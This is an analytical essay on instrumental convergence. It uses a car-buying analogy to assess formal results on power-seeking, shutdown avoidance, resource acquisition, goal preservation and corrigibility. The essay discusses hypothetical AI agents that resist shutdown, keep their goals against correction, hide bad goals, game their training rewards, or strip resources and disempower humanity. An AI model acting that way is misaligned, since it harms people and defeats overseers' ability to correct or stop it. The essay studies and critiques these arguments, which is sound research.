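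The figures on cars are even harder to extend to other kinds of agents. Americans buy cars partly because they have to physically get to work, which a program looking for a proof doesn't need to do. Even among people, the share of poor families with a car ranged from 4 per cent in Baltimore to 60 per cent in Spokane, so the 92 per cent of American households that have a car are a poor guide to what most possible agents would do.

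## Can it be proved that most possible goals favour the same means?

A theorist can draw goals at random, work out the best option for each, and count how many share the same one. The count is a matter of mathematics, though nobody can survey possible agents as the Census surveys households. Whether we can learn anything about real agents from the count depends on how the theorist drew the goals and what the options cost.

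### Three destinations or one

A woman is deciding whether to buy a car. With a car, she can spend the day at her parents' house, the hospital or the concert hall. Without one, she stays at home. Assume she will buy the car only if she will use it, so the two choices lead to different outcomes.

We don't know what she wants, so we give each of the four outcomes a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. One is staying at home and the other three are trips, so the probability that she should buy the car is 3/4.

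This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, or even on the utilities being independent, as long as every ranking is equally likely. With *n* destinations instead of three, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the town would need nine to reach Arbital's threshold of 90 per cent.

So far the car has been free. Suppose now that it takes *c* off the value of any trip, and that utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If staying at home is worth *u*, a trip has to be worth more than *u* + *c* to justify the car. Each trip falls short with probability *u* + *c*, and all three fall short with probability (*u* + *c*)³. Averaging over the possible values of *u* gives the probability that at least one trip is good enough:

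∫₀^(1−*c*) [1 − (*u* + *c*)³] d*u* = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

| Cost of the car (*c*) | Probability that buying is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

A car that costs a quarter of the whole range of utilities turns a clear majority into a coin toss.

The way we draw goals matters just as much. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents want to stay at home. Then at most 40 per cent favour the car, even if it is free, and adding destinations can't raise that figure. Or suppose that each agent likes all three trips equally. Then we draw only one number for travel and one for home, and the probability that an agent favours the car falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

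Treating the outcomes alike is a natural assumption for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but it isn't the only possible one. Most of the disagreement about the formal results is about which predictions this assumption justifies.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to prove something about each goal separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a world made up of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. What it can do there depends on the resources it sends, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region,

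*U*(*s*) = Σ *U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ),

and picks a feasible plan with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the agent will still take resources from such a region. Their result counters the argument, made by some critics of Omohundro and Bostrom, that powerful AI systems would leave people alone out of indifference. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within one region that brings in new resources and permanently uses up none, though it may need some to get started. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate enough to replace it. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

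The proof takes only a few lines. A plan that takes nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best unaided plan, while a plan that uses the new resources does better than that. The agent doesn't care what happens in the region, so nothing there can make up the difference.

Caring a little about the region isn't enough to protect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can get 10 units of value from the rest of the world without using timber from a forest, or 14 if it uses some. If the condition of the forest itself can make a difference of at most 3 to the agent, every optimal plan takes something from the forest, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If it can make a difference of 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might or might not leave the trees standing.

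Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, while flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives different weights to different regions. If it gives one region no weight, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it gives the region some weight, it flips or burns every 0 there except perhaps one. Either outcome would be bad for anyone who lived in that region and liked it as it was.

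The model can also include transport, if we suppose that an agent has no influence over distant regions until it obtains and spends whatever it needs to travel there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call space travel a convergent subgoal because each new region gives the agent something to rearrange or use.

The theorem covers any goal that meets its conditions, but it doesn't show how many goals do. In the town, the baker's van is close to a cheap lunch, because it costs money at first and then earns it back. The concert-goer's car never repays its price, so the theorem gives her no reason to buy one. The model also makes resources look more attractive than they often are. Extra resources never do harm, and time spent gathering them doesn't matter because only the final state counts. So the model can't represent the goal of Gallow's milk deliverer, who wants the milk to arrive as soon as possible.

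Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply their result to the part of the universe where humans live. They predict that an agent with no special concern for it would trade with people only while trade brought in more than taking things by force. Which brings in more is an empirical question that depends on the agent's abilities and the resources that force would use up. They argue that Earth would be worth stripping, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This may well be right for an agent powerful enough to ignore resistance, but it isn't part of the proof.

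### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, returned to counting goals and proved a much more general version of the four-outcome result. They used the Markov decision process, the usual model for AI systems that learn from rewards. It consists of states, actions that move the agent between states (perhaps with some randomness), and a reward for being in each state. A reward *t* steps away is discounted by multiplying it by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximises the total discounted reward.

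Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure it by how well an agent could do on average if someone handed it a goal at random. Let *V*\*(*s*, γ) be the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*. The power of that state is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over random reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it. The fraction at the front turns a total over the whole future into an average per step.

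Suppose the woman with the car has to pick one of her three destinations and stay there for good. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three random rewards averages 3/4, so owning the car has a power of 3/4. Staying at home for good has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The paper defines seeking power as moving to a state with more of it, so buying the car counts as seeking power.

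Suppose the rewards are 10 for home, 4 for the parent's house, 2 for the hospital and 1 for the concert hall. If the woman cares only about where she ends up, she doesn't buy the car. But if we swap the rewards for home and the parent's house, she does. We can make the same swap in every reward function that favours home, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the car as favour home.

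Turner and colleagues prove that this argument works whenever one option contains a relabelled copy of everything that another option offers, as long as the agent can't reach those states another way. At least as many arrangements of the rewards then favour the larger option as favour the smaller, which is all the paper means by "most", so a tie would count. If the copy is exact, including the time at which the agent arrives in each state, the result holds for any value of γ. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run, the larger option only has to copy the states where the agent could stay or the loops it could repeat, so the result applies to many more environments.

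Whether most goals favour the same means depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next reward, so if rewards are random and independent, it is as likely to step towards a room with few options as towards one with many.

The paper is mainly about shutdown. In its simplest example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, after which it can do nothing else. The two rooms together contain three states in which the agent could stay for good, so the example has the same structure as the car and its three destinations. The 2021 paper proved that avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of all arrangements of the rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters, the same fraction as our 18 rankings in 24.

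The fraction can be much higher when the agent has more options to lose. Turner and colleagues consider the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes in a single final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions favour survival, even though few of them resemble the real score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million would make it best to die immediately.

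### More power can be a detour

The theorem is not true by definition, even though the paper defines power as being well placed to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the move that leads to less power is best for two-thirds of random reward functions.

A similar case can arise in the town. Suppose the parent's house and the concert hall are within walking distance and the hospital isn't. Going to the car dealer first leaves all three within reach, and the best of three random places is worth 3/4 on average. Walking straight off leaves only two within reach, and the better of two is worth 2/3 on average. But two people in three like one of the nearby places best, and if they want to get there soon, the dealer is a detour. Power averages over all goals, so a few people who badly need the hospital can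 raise the average without changing what most people should do.

So the theorem depends on how the environment is structured, and its conditions can fail. They hold most clearly when one choice permanently rules out the other, as shutdown does. Buying a car suits the argument less well because people can put off the purchase or reverse it.

The 2021 results also assume that the agent always acts optimally and can see the whole state of a fairly simple world. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

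Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumptions of optimal choice and full information. They considered many decision-making procedures, including optimal ones, random ones and ones learned from experience, and found that many are retargetable, meaning that you can steer them towards different outcomes by changing their settings. If you can aim a procedure at any of three destinations as easily as at home, it will go to one of the three under most of its settings, even if it is far from optimal. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable, and that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

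By May 2023 he thought much less of the original theorem. He added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online post about it, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He complained that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Training uses rewards to adjust a system, but the trained system need not be trying to get reward, so a count of reward functions isn't a count of the goals that trained systems end up with. He thought the 2022 paper handled this better.

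### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions what follows from it. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state in the same small environment at 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, even though most ways of rearranging its values would make it avoid shutdown.

He also doesn't think the number of rearrangements measures how easily the agent could have had other values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal of some kind, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

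I think this objection succeeds against anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast. The theorem applies even when we know exactly what an agent wants. If a woman wants only to stay at home, we could reassign that one desire to any of four outcomes, and in three of those four cases she would go to the car dealer. In a town where 60 per cent of people want to stay at home, three-quarters of the arrangements would still favour the car, but no more than 40 per cent of the people would buy one.

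The counting argument is more useful when we are ignorant. If we have no reason to think that an agent would rather be at home than at the hospital, treating all the arrangements as equally likely fairly describes what we know. Turner and colleagues defend their result in roughly this way. They say that without other information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking, but add that we do have other information, since designers try to specify good reward functions. They think it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks that an intelligent system with decent though imperfect training would reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is a disagreement about training, which neither the theorem nor the example of the old lady can settle.

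Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorem's predictions depend on how many states we count. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything in the other rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is sound, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then we shouldn't have relied on the number of states to predict that agents would avoid shutdown.

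The result for the car can be changed in the same way. If staying at home is divided into ten outcomes, such as reading, cooking and sleeping late, and each is given its own random utility, the probability that the car is the better choice falls from 75 per cent to 3/13, or about 23 per cent, though nothing in the town has changed.

One could answer that most goals worth worrying about concern the outside world. An agent with such a goal values everything in Dreamland equally, so Dreamland counts as a single outcome, and most such goals again favour the rooms. That seems a reasonable way to rescue the result, but it adds an assumption about what agents want, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

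Thorstad also points out that the theorem is far from the conclusion people draw from it. It is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the claim that agents will take resources from others is a conjecture. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to reach one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. One agent can have this kind of power without taking any from another. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by speaking up, so each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't give way to each other, but says that someone still has to work out exactly when.

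### Biases from random desires

Gallow also starts from random desires, and asks which choices they tend to make rational. In *Instrumental Divergence* he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and leaving more choices for later. These tendencies hold across many random agents but don't guarantee what any one of them will do.

Such a bias can be slight. Suppose a woman can take either of two buses whose destinations she knows, or a mystery tour that goes to one of two other places with equal probability. The utilities of the four places are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tour is worth the average of its two places. If that average is *m*, both buses are worse with probability *m*², and the mean of *m*² is 7/24. She therefore chooses the tour about 29 per cent of the time and each bus about 35 per cent. The tour's share is slightly below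 a third because an average of two utilities is less likely to be extremely high than a single one.

By Gallow's standard the known destinations are favoured, since each has a better than one in three chance of being chosen. But if you bet that she would avoid the tour, you would lose more than a quarter of the time. There was a stronger bias towards keeping choices open when the car was free, but we saw that a cost of about 0.25 is enough to cancel it.

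According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some subgoals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. Part of the reason, Thorstad reports, is that a bias towards keeping options open isn't a bias towards making them as secure as possible. For example, a woman who likes having a car available has no particular reason to buy a second one in case the first breaks down. And disempowering humans could close off options as well as protect them, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

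### Can situations be ranked by power?

Tarsney wants to preserve what he thinks is right about the convergence claim without assuming, as Turner and colleagues do, that goals are rewards that add up over time. His agents maximise expected utility as they move through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree makes certain lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The wider the range of lotteries, the more power the position confers.

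He also assumes less about random goals than we did with our uniform distribution. He requires that swapping outcomes leave the probabilities unchanged, that every range of possible utility functions have some chance of occurring, and that agents almost never value all the outcomes equally. A result that holds for every such distribution doesn't depend on a convenient choice of numbers.

He therefore distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as to choose less, and strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1. The strength he can prove depends on how the more powerful position compares with the less powerful one.

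| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each of them slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and others besides | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to adjust each of them slightly in any direction | Strict |

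The absolute result holds because an agent that can adjust its favourite lottery in any direction can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This makes the agent better off, whatever it wants.

The car belongs in the third row, because her three destinations include a relabelled copy of staying at home but not staying at home itself. Here, Tarsney's general result shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. In the car example the agent was more likely to choose it, but extra options sometimes add nothing. In Tarsney's example, one choice gives outcome A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The other choice offers two lotteries, one giving A 1/3 and B 1/2, the other giving A 1/6 and B 2/3, with C at 1/6 in both. Everyone who prefers A to B takes the single lottery and everyone who prefers B to A takes the pair, so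 random agents split evenly between the two choices.

Many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every position and predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

We can illustrate the choice in his proof with a bus that takes passengers to one of four places at random. An exclusion pass lets you rule out one place, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each. A favourites pass lets you raise the chance of one place to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. A passenger who would be happy anywhere but the hospital should buy the exclusion pass, because it guarantees her a place she likes, while the favourites pass would give her only a 5/6 chance. A passenger who cares only about getting to the concert hall should buy the favourites pass, which gives her a 1/2 chance instead of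 1/3.

Nearly all agents will buy the exclusion pass if nearly all are easy to please, and the favourites pass if nearly all are hard to please. Either can happen when preferences are spread evenly over the four places, with as many agents loving the hospital as the concert hall, and as many dreading it. So to know which pass gives more useful power, we need to know something about agents' goals, though we don't need to know which places they prefer.

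Tarsney concludes that convergence is real but may not help us predict much, because actual choices can't always be ranked by power. He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could be in a better position, whatever its goals, and being very close to absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent might accept a considerable risk to gain that power. If its expected utility is 0.6 without the power, 0.9 with it and 0 if the attempt fails, it should try whenever the risk of failure is below one in three.

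Even this assumes that the agent has no aversion to seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities may roughly cancel out. But an agent with a strong enough aversion would refuse to seek power, so we can't claim that every agent will seek it.

Tarsney expects his results to matter most for AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They would be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power, and where seeking more power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. The townspeople are clearly in the second situation, and once a car costs money, Tarsney's table doesn't rank buying one against keeping the cash.

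## If transport is useful for most aims, will most agents pursue it, and how far?

A woman who needs a car to get to the hospital notices that her neighbour leaves his keys in the ignition. His car would give her more options, and so more power as Turner and colleagues' theorem defines it, but she leaves it where it is, as almost anyone would.

Thorstad separates the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim from a third that is easily confused with them. This third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue some means so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. In the town, a small-scale version would be that most people would take a car from whoever had one. In most American towns, a car would help most people and most households have one, but hardly anyone steals one.

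Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because he values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare as well as money. He might compromise these values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

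The woman's choice is easy to put into numbers. Suppose reaching her appointments is worth 100 to her, and the neighbour's car would raise her chance of reaching them from 70 to 95 per cent. If *V* is the value of the goal, Δ*p* the increase in its probability and *H* the harm as she counts it, she takes the car only if

Δ*p* · *V* > *H*.

The left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25. If she counts the wrong to her neighbour as a loss of 40, she won't take it.

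*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. The theft would serve the woman's health but damage several other things she cares about.

### An agent with only one goal

The obvious reply is that the agent leaves the car alone only because *H* is set at 40. An agent that cared only about getting to the appointments would set *H* at zero and take the car. It might still hold back if it expected the police to catch it, because being jailed would make it miss appointments, but it would take the car once that risk was gone. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do better some other way.

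Thorstad replies that we need a reason to expect anyone to build such an agent. He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody needs to fear that. Catastrophe requires much worse misalignment. One possibility is what he calls catastrophic underweighting, where the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Another is rapid swamping, where the agent values its goal so highly that achievable amounts of success outweigh even that harm. The woman would steal the car if *H* were cut from 40 to 4, which would be underweighting, or if *H* stayed at 40 and *V* rose from 100 to 1,000, which would be swamping.

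People who expect such agents point to the way developers train AI systems. Training often rewards a stand-in for what the developers want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. A goal that works in training can also go wrong in new environments. One agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs.

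Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which ruled out infecting people and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that designers won't have to give advanced systems goals as crude one-line instructions. He also notes that many of the worst examples involve very simple systems.

This is a good reply to the worry that a machine will misread "cure cancer" because it can't grasp what people mean, but it is less useful as evidence about motives. A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still do something else in the middle of a long task, and a system can understand what people value without being motivated by it. Thorstad accepts that developers may find bad goals hard to detect, partly because a system with such goals would have a reason to hide them. His argument makes single-minded agents seem less likely, but it doesn't give a probability, and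 he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic conclusion.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the convergence scenario is ruled out altogether, because no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function. He takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the idea that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, rather than maximizing one number. Someone buying a product, for example, weighs its price, safety, reliability and looks, and the list soon grows too long to write down. In his view, the number of possible outcomes then grows too quickly for a computer to handle.

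The first part describes the woman well, since she wants to reach the hospital, pay her rent, sleep enough and stay on good terms with her neighbour. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Drivers end up at the same petrol stations without calculating the exact value of a tank of petrol, and agents can converge on getting fuel with only a rough estimate of what it is worth. Ashby's idea does support a limit on how much an agent will want, because someone who needs her tank between a quarter full and full has no use for a tanker of petrol.

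### Giving up the trip

An agent can also decline a useful means because it costs too much, even if it has no moral objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes an instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends. This seems to imply that she must pursue whatever her ends require. Kant similarly held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their power.

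There are two ways to read such a principle. Suppose a person intends an end *E* and believes that a means *M* is necessary for it. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend *M*. On the wide reading, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, rationality requires only that she not intend *E* and believe *M* is necessary while failing to intend *M*. She can meet this requirement by giving up *E* as well as by intending *M*.

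A woman plans to spend a weekend at a friend's cottage in the hills. No bus or taxi will take her there and nobody can lend her a car, so she would have to buy one for 4,000. Having a car is therefore a landmark for the trip, but the weekend is worth only 300 to her, so she stays at home. Perhaps she realises that she really wanted to see her friend, who can come to her by train. She can't rationally go on intending to visit the cottage while refusing to get a car.

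So an agent may not pursue a means even when it is strictly necessary. Landmarks describe only the plans that reach a goal, and someone who drops the goal doesn't follow any of them. To predict whether the woman will buy a car, we need to know how much she wants the weekend as well as what it requires. If the trip were for treatment that would save her life, she would probably find the 4,000.

She no longer intends to go to the cottage, but she would still like to, and she would accept a lift if someone offered her one on Friday. She dropped the plan because the money would do more for her other aims. An agent that cared only about the cottage would have no better use for its money and would spend all of it on getting there. The option of giving up an end therefore mostly restrains agents with several ends, as scruples do.

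### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality allows even a single-minded agent to abandon its goal. They dispute one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that rational agents will tend to keep their goals intact. The usual argument for that claim is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still wants to.

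Suppose an agent wants only to spend its weekends at the cottage. It does everything this goal requires until Thursday, when it alters itself so that it no longer has the goal. After that, it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the required means to a goal one has. The agent may be criticized for choosing its ends badly, but they regard choosing ends well as a separate kind of rationality, one that the convergence argument doesn't rely on.

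The difficulty is that on Thursday the agent will still use its current goal to decide whether to change that goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a machine that makes paperclips and is deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips while it decides, so it chooses the option that would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always to stay as it is. In the same way, if keeping its goal would give the agent 50 weekends a year at the cottage and changing it would give none, the agent will rank keeping the goal higher on Thursday.

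Southan and colleagues can accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, because they claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid abandoning it. They may be right if rationality means never neglecting the means to a goal you currently hold. But most of the formal work deals with expected-utility maximisers, for which rationality means always choosing the action that their present goal ranks highest, and by that standard the alteration on Thursday is a mistake. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suspected that the dispute was only about words. The commenter was worried about systems that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and such a system wouldn't choose to stop wanting it, whatever we call the principle it follows.

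Even a maximiser doesn't always keep its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI kidnapping the paperclip machine and ordering it to start caring about ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine would best serve its present goal by giving that goal up. He expects such exceptions only in special strategic situations.

The timing problem makes little difference for transport. It applies to preserving goals, not to acquiring cars or money, and anyone who still wants to reach the cottage has a reason to find a way there. It also concerns what rationality permits, so someone predicting an agent's behaviour would need evidence that agents do drop their goals when the means become expensive.

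### More useful than what?

The arguments so far have been about whether agents will pursue general means, given that those means are useful. Sharadin questions the claim that they are useful. He shows that if promoting a goal means making it more likely than it would be on some baseline, the obvious baselines all fail.

If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never count as promoting a goal, because we would be comparing it with itself. Yet suppose a job applicant, Artie, is certain to get a post at Princeton as long as he leaves the committee alone. Doing nothing is then the only way for him to promote his goal.

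We could instead compare doing an action with not doing it. Suppose a woman can take a bus or a train to her parent's house, and either is certain to get her there. If she didn't take the bus, she would take the train, so her chance of arriving is the same whether or not she takes the bus. On this account, taking the bus doesn't promote her visit, even though it guarantees that she arrives.

A third account compares the probability just after the action with the probability just before. Here Sharadin returns to Artie, who now wants tenure.

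| Artie's plan | Chance that he adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish occasionally | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. If he then decides to publish occasionally, it falls to 0.75. The account implies that publishing occasionally works against him getting tenure, which is absurd when the alternative might have been not to publish at all.

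Sharadin's solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing *a* rather than *b* promotes goal *G* if

Pr(*G* | *a*) > Pr(*G* | *b*).

Taking the bus promotes the visit compared with staying at home, but not compared with taking the train. Sharadin applies this to the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none does promote nearly every goal, but this is alarming only if agents will often have only those two options. He compares it with the claim that Brett, whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people, which sounds much less alarming once you learn that the alternative is cooking and eating poison.

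A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be alarming in many more situations. Sharadin thinks many goals provide no such reason. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He even suggests that if every agent had a basic income, the choice between extreme resources and none would not arise. He reaches the same conclusion about accounts that measure promotion by how closely the world comes to match a goal. On such an account, counting 99 per cent of the sand on a beach promotes the goal of counting all of it more than counting half does.

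Sharadin's argument is a good reply to anyone who shows only that resources are better than nothing. It also explains why "a car would help" was so uninformative when taxis were available. But the gum example depends on the two probabilities being exactly equal. The shop might have raised its price, or sold its last packet to someone who would resell it for fifty dollars. If there is any chance of this, the million makes success very slightly more likely, so it promotes the goal by Sharadin's own definition. Bostrom's agent has the same kind of reason to recheck its 32 paperclips.

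Sharadin deliberately doesn't address how strong such reasons are, though he thinks they are probably very weak. The woman in the town has other aims and could ignore a very weak reason to become a millionaire. But even a very weak reason would be enough for an agent that cared only about the gum and could get the million instantly without giving anything up. A basic income wouldn't restrain that agent, because it would still be choosing between a moderate amount and a larger one.

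### Buying a ticket without wanting tickets

How far an agent pursues a means also depends on why the agent wants it. In Arbital's example, people on an aeroplane won't buy another ticket if an observer offers them one, because they already have a way to get where they are going. The observer expects them to buy it because he mistakenly thinks they have a drive to buy tickets.

The same reasoning explains why a chess program usually protects its pawns but sacrifices one when that is the best way to reach checkmate. It also explains why someone who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for timber, even if most other goals she might have had would favour doing so.

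An agent that wants transport only as a means has no reason to acquire more than its aim requires, which helps anyone who wants to control what it pursues. But there may also be no separate drive to remove. A designer who searched an AI system for a desire to acquire resources might not find one, and the system would still acquire them whenever its plans required it.

Some agents do want the means for its own sake. Arbital points out that people evolved curiosity as a separate drive, although a pure planner would seek only the information it expected to use. Plenty of people love cars in the same way. Thorstad mentions an artificial agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It behaved like Simmel's miser, and an observer couldn't have predicted when it would stop from knowing that keys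 are useful for opening chests.

### The cake and the restaurant

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that subgoals come with limits. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts. But if the oven melts or the eggs break while the baker is out buying cocoa powder, the trip has failed in its purpose. Because buying cocoa is a subgoal, it carries an unstated condition that the baker must not ruin anything else the cake needs.

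Now suppose the baker is one of several chefs who care only about the long-term success of their restaurant. The cake has become a subgoal. Nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will order, so the baker should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be useful later. She should also put the leftover eggs where the other chefs will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are.

Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost everything a restaurant does. If a cook's terminal goal were to make a cake, she might take as many plates as she could before anyone else did. But if the cake is a subgoal of running the restaurant, she has a reason to leave plates for the others and even to wash a few. Much the same is true of a family that shares a car. The daughter who takes it to the cinema puts the keys back and leaves enough petrol for her mother's drive to the hospital.

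Wentworth and Lorell hope to use this to build safer AI. The considerate chef's behaviour resembles what alignment researchers call corrigibility, which roughly means being willing to let people correct you or shut you down. They suggest that a system might have no terminal goal and treat everything it does as a subgoal. It would then avoid interfering with the means that most agents need, whatever their aims.

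One commenter objected that the chefs get along because they want the same thing. The commenter argued that two agents who know they share a terminal goal will coordinate, and that subgoals add nothing to the explanation. The commenter predicted that an agent built to pursue generally useful means would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason it would respect agents with other terminal goals.

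Wentworth replied that the objection was about subagents, whereas he had meant subgoals. He thinks of each subgoal as a problem with constraints that keep its solution from interfering with other subgoals. He hopes that many different terminal goals will lead to roughly the same constraints. If they do, a system that obeys them could work alongside agents that want different things. It might still build batteries and robots, but only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and it would leave them available for others to use.

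Another commenter suggested thinking of the constraints as prices. An AI that ran thousands of robots could set an internal price for iron ore and for each hour of a robot's time, and charge each task for what it took from the others. Wentworth accepted this and said he didn't particularly expect hard constraints. On this view, different goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up something like property rights.

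The argument is right that a planner sharing resources among its own subgoals needs something like prices, but those prices measure what the resources are worth to that planner. Suppose the family has one car on Friday evening, and the hospital visit is worth 50 and the film 20. Someone who cares about both will see that taking the car to the film means giving up a visit worth 50, and will keep the car for the visit. A stranger who cares only about the film gives that loss no weight unless somebody charges her for it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. A commenter made a similar point about cockroaches, whose interests the chefs' rules barely protect.

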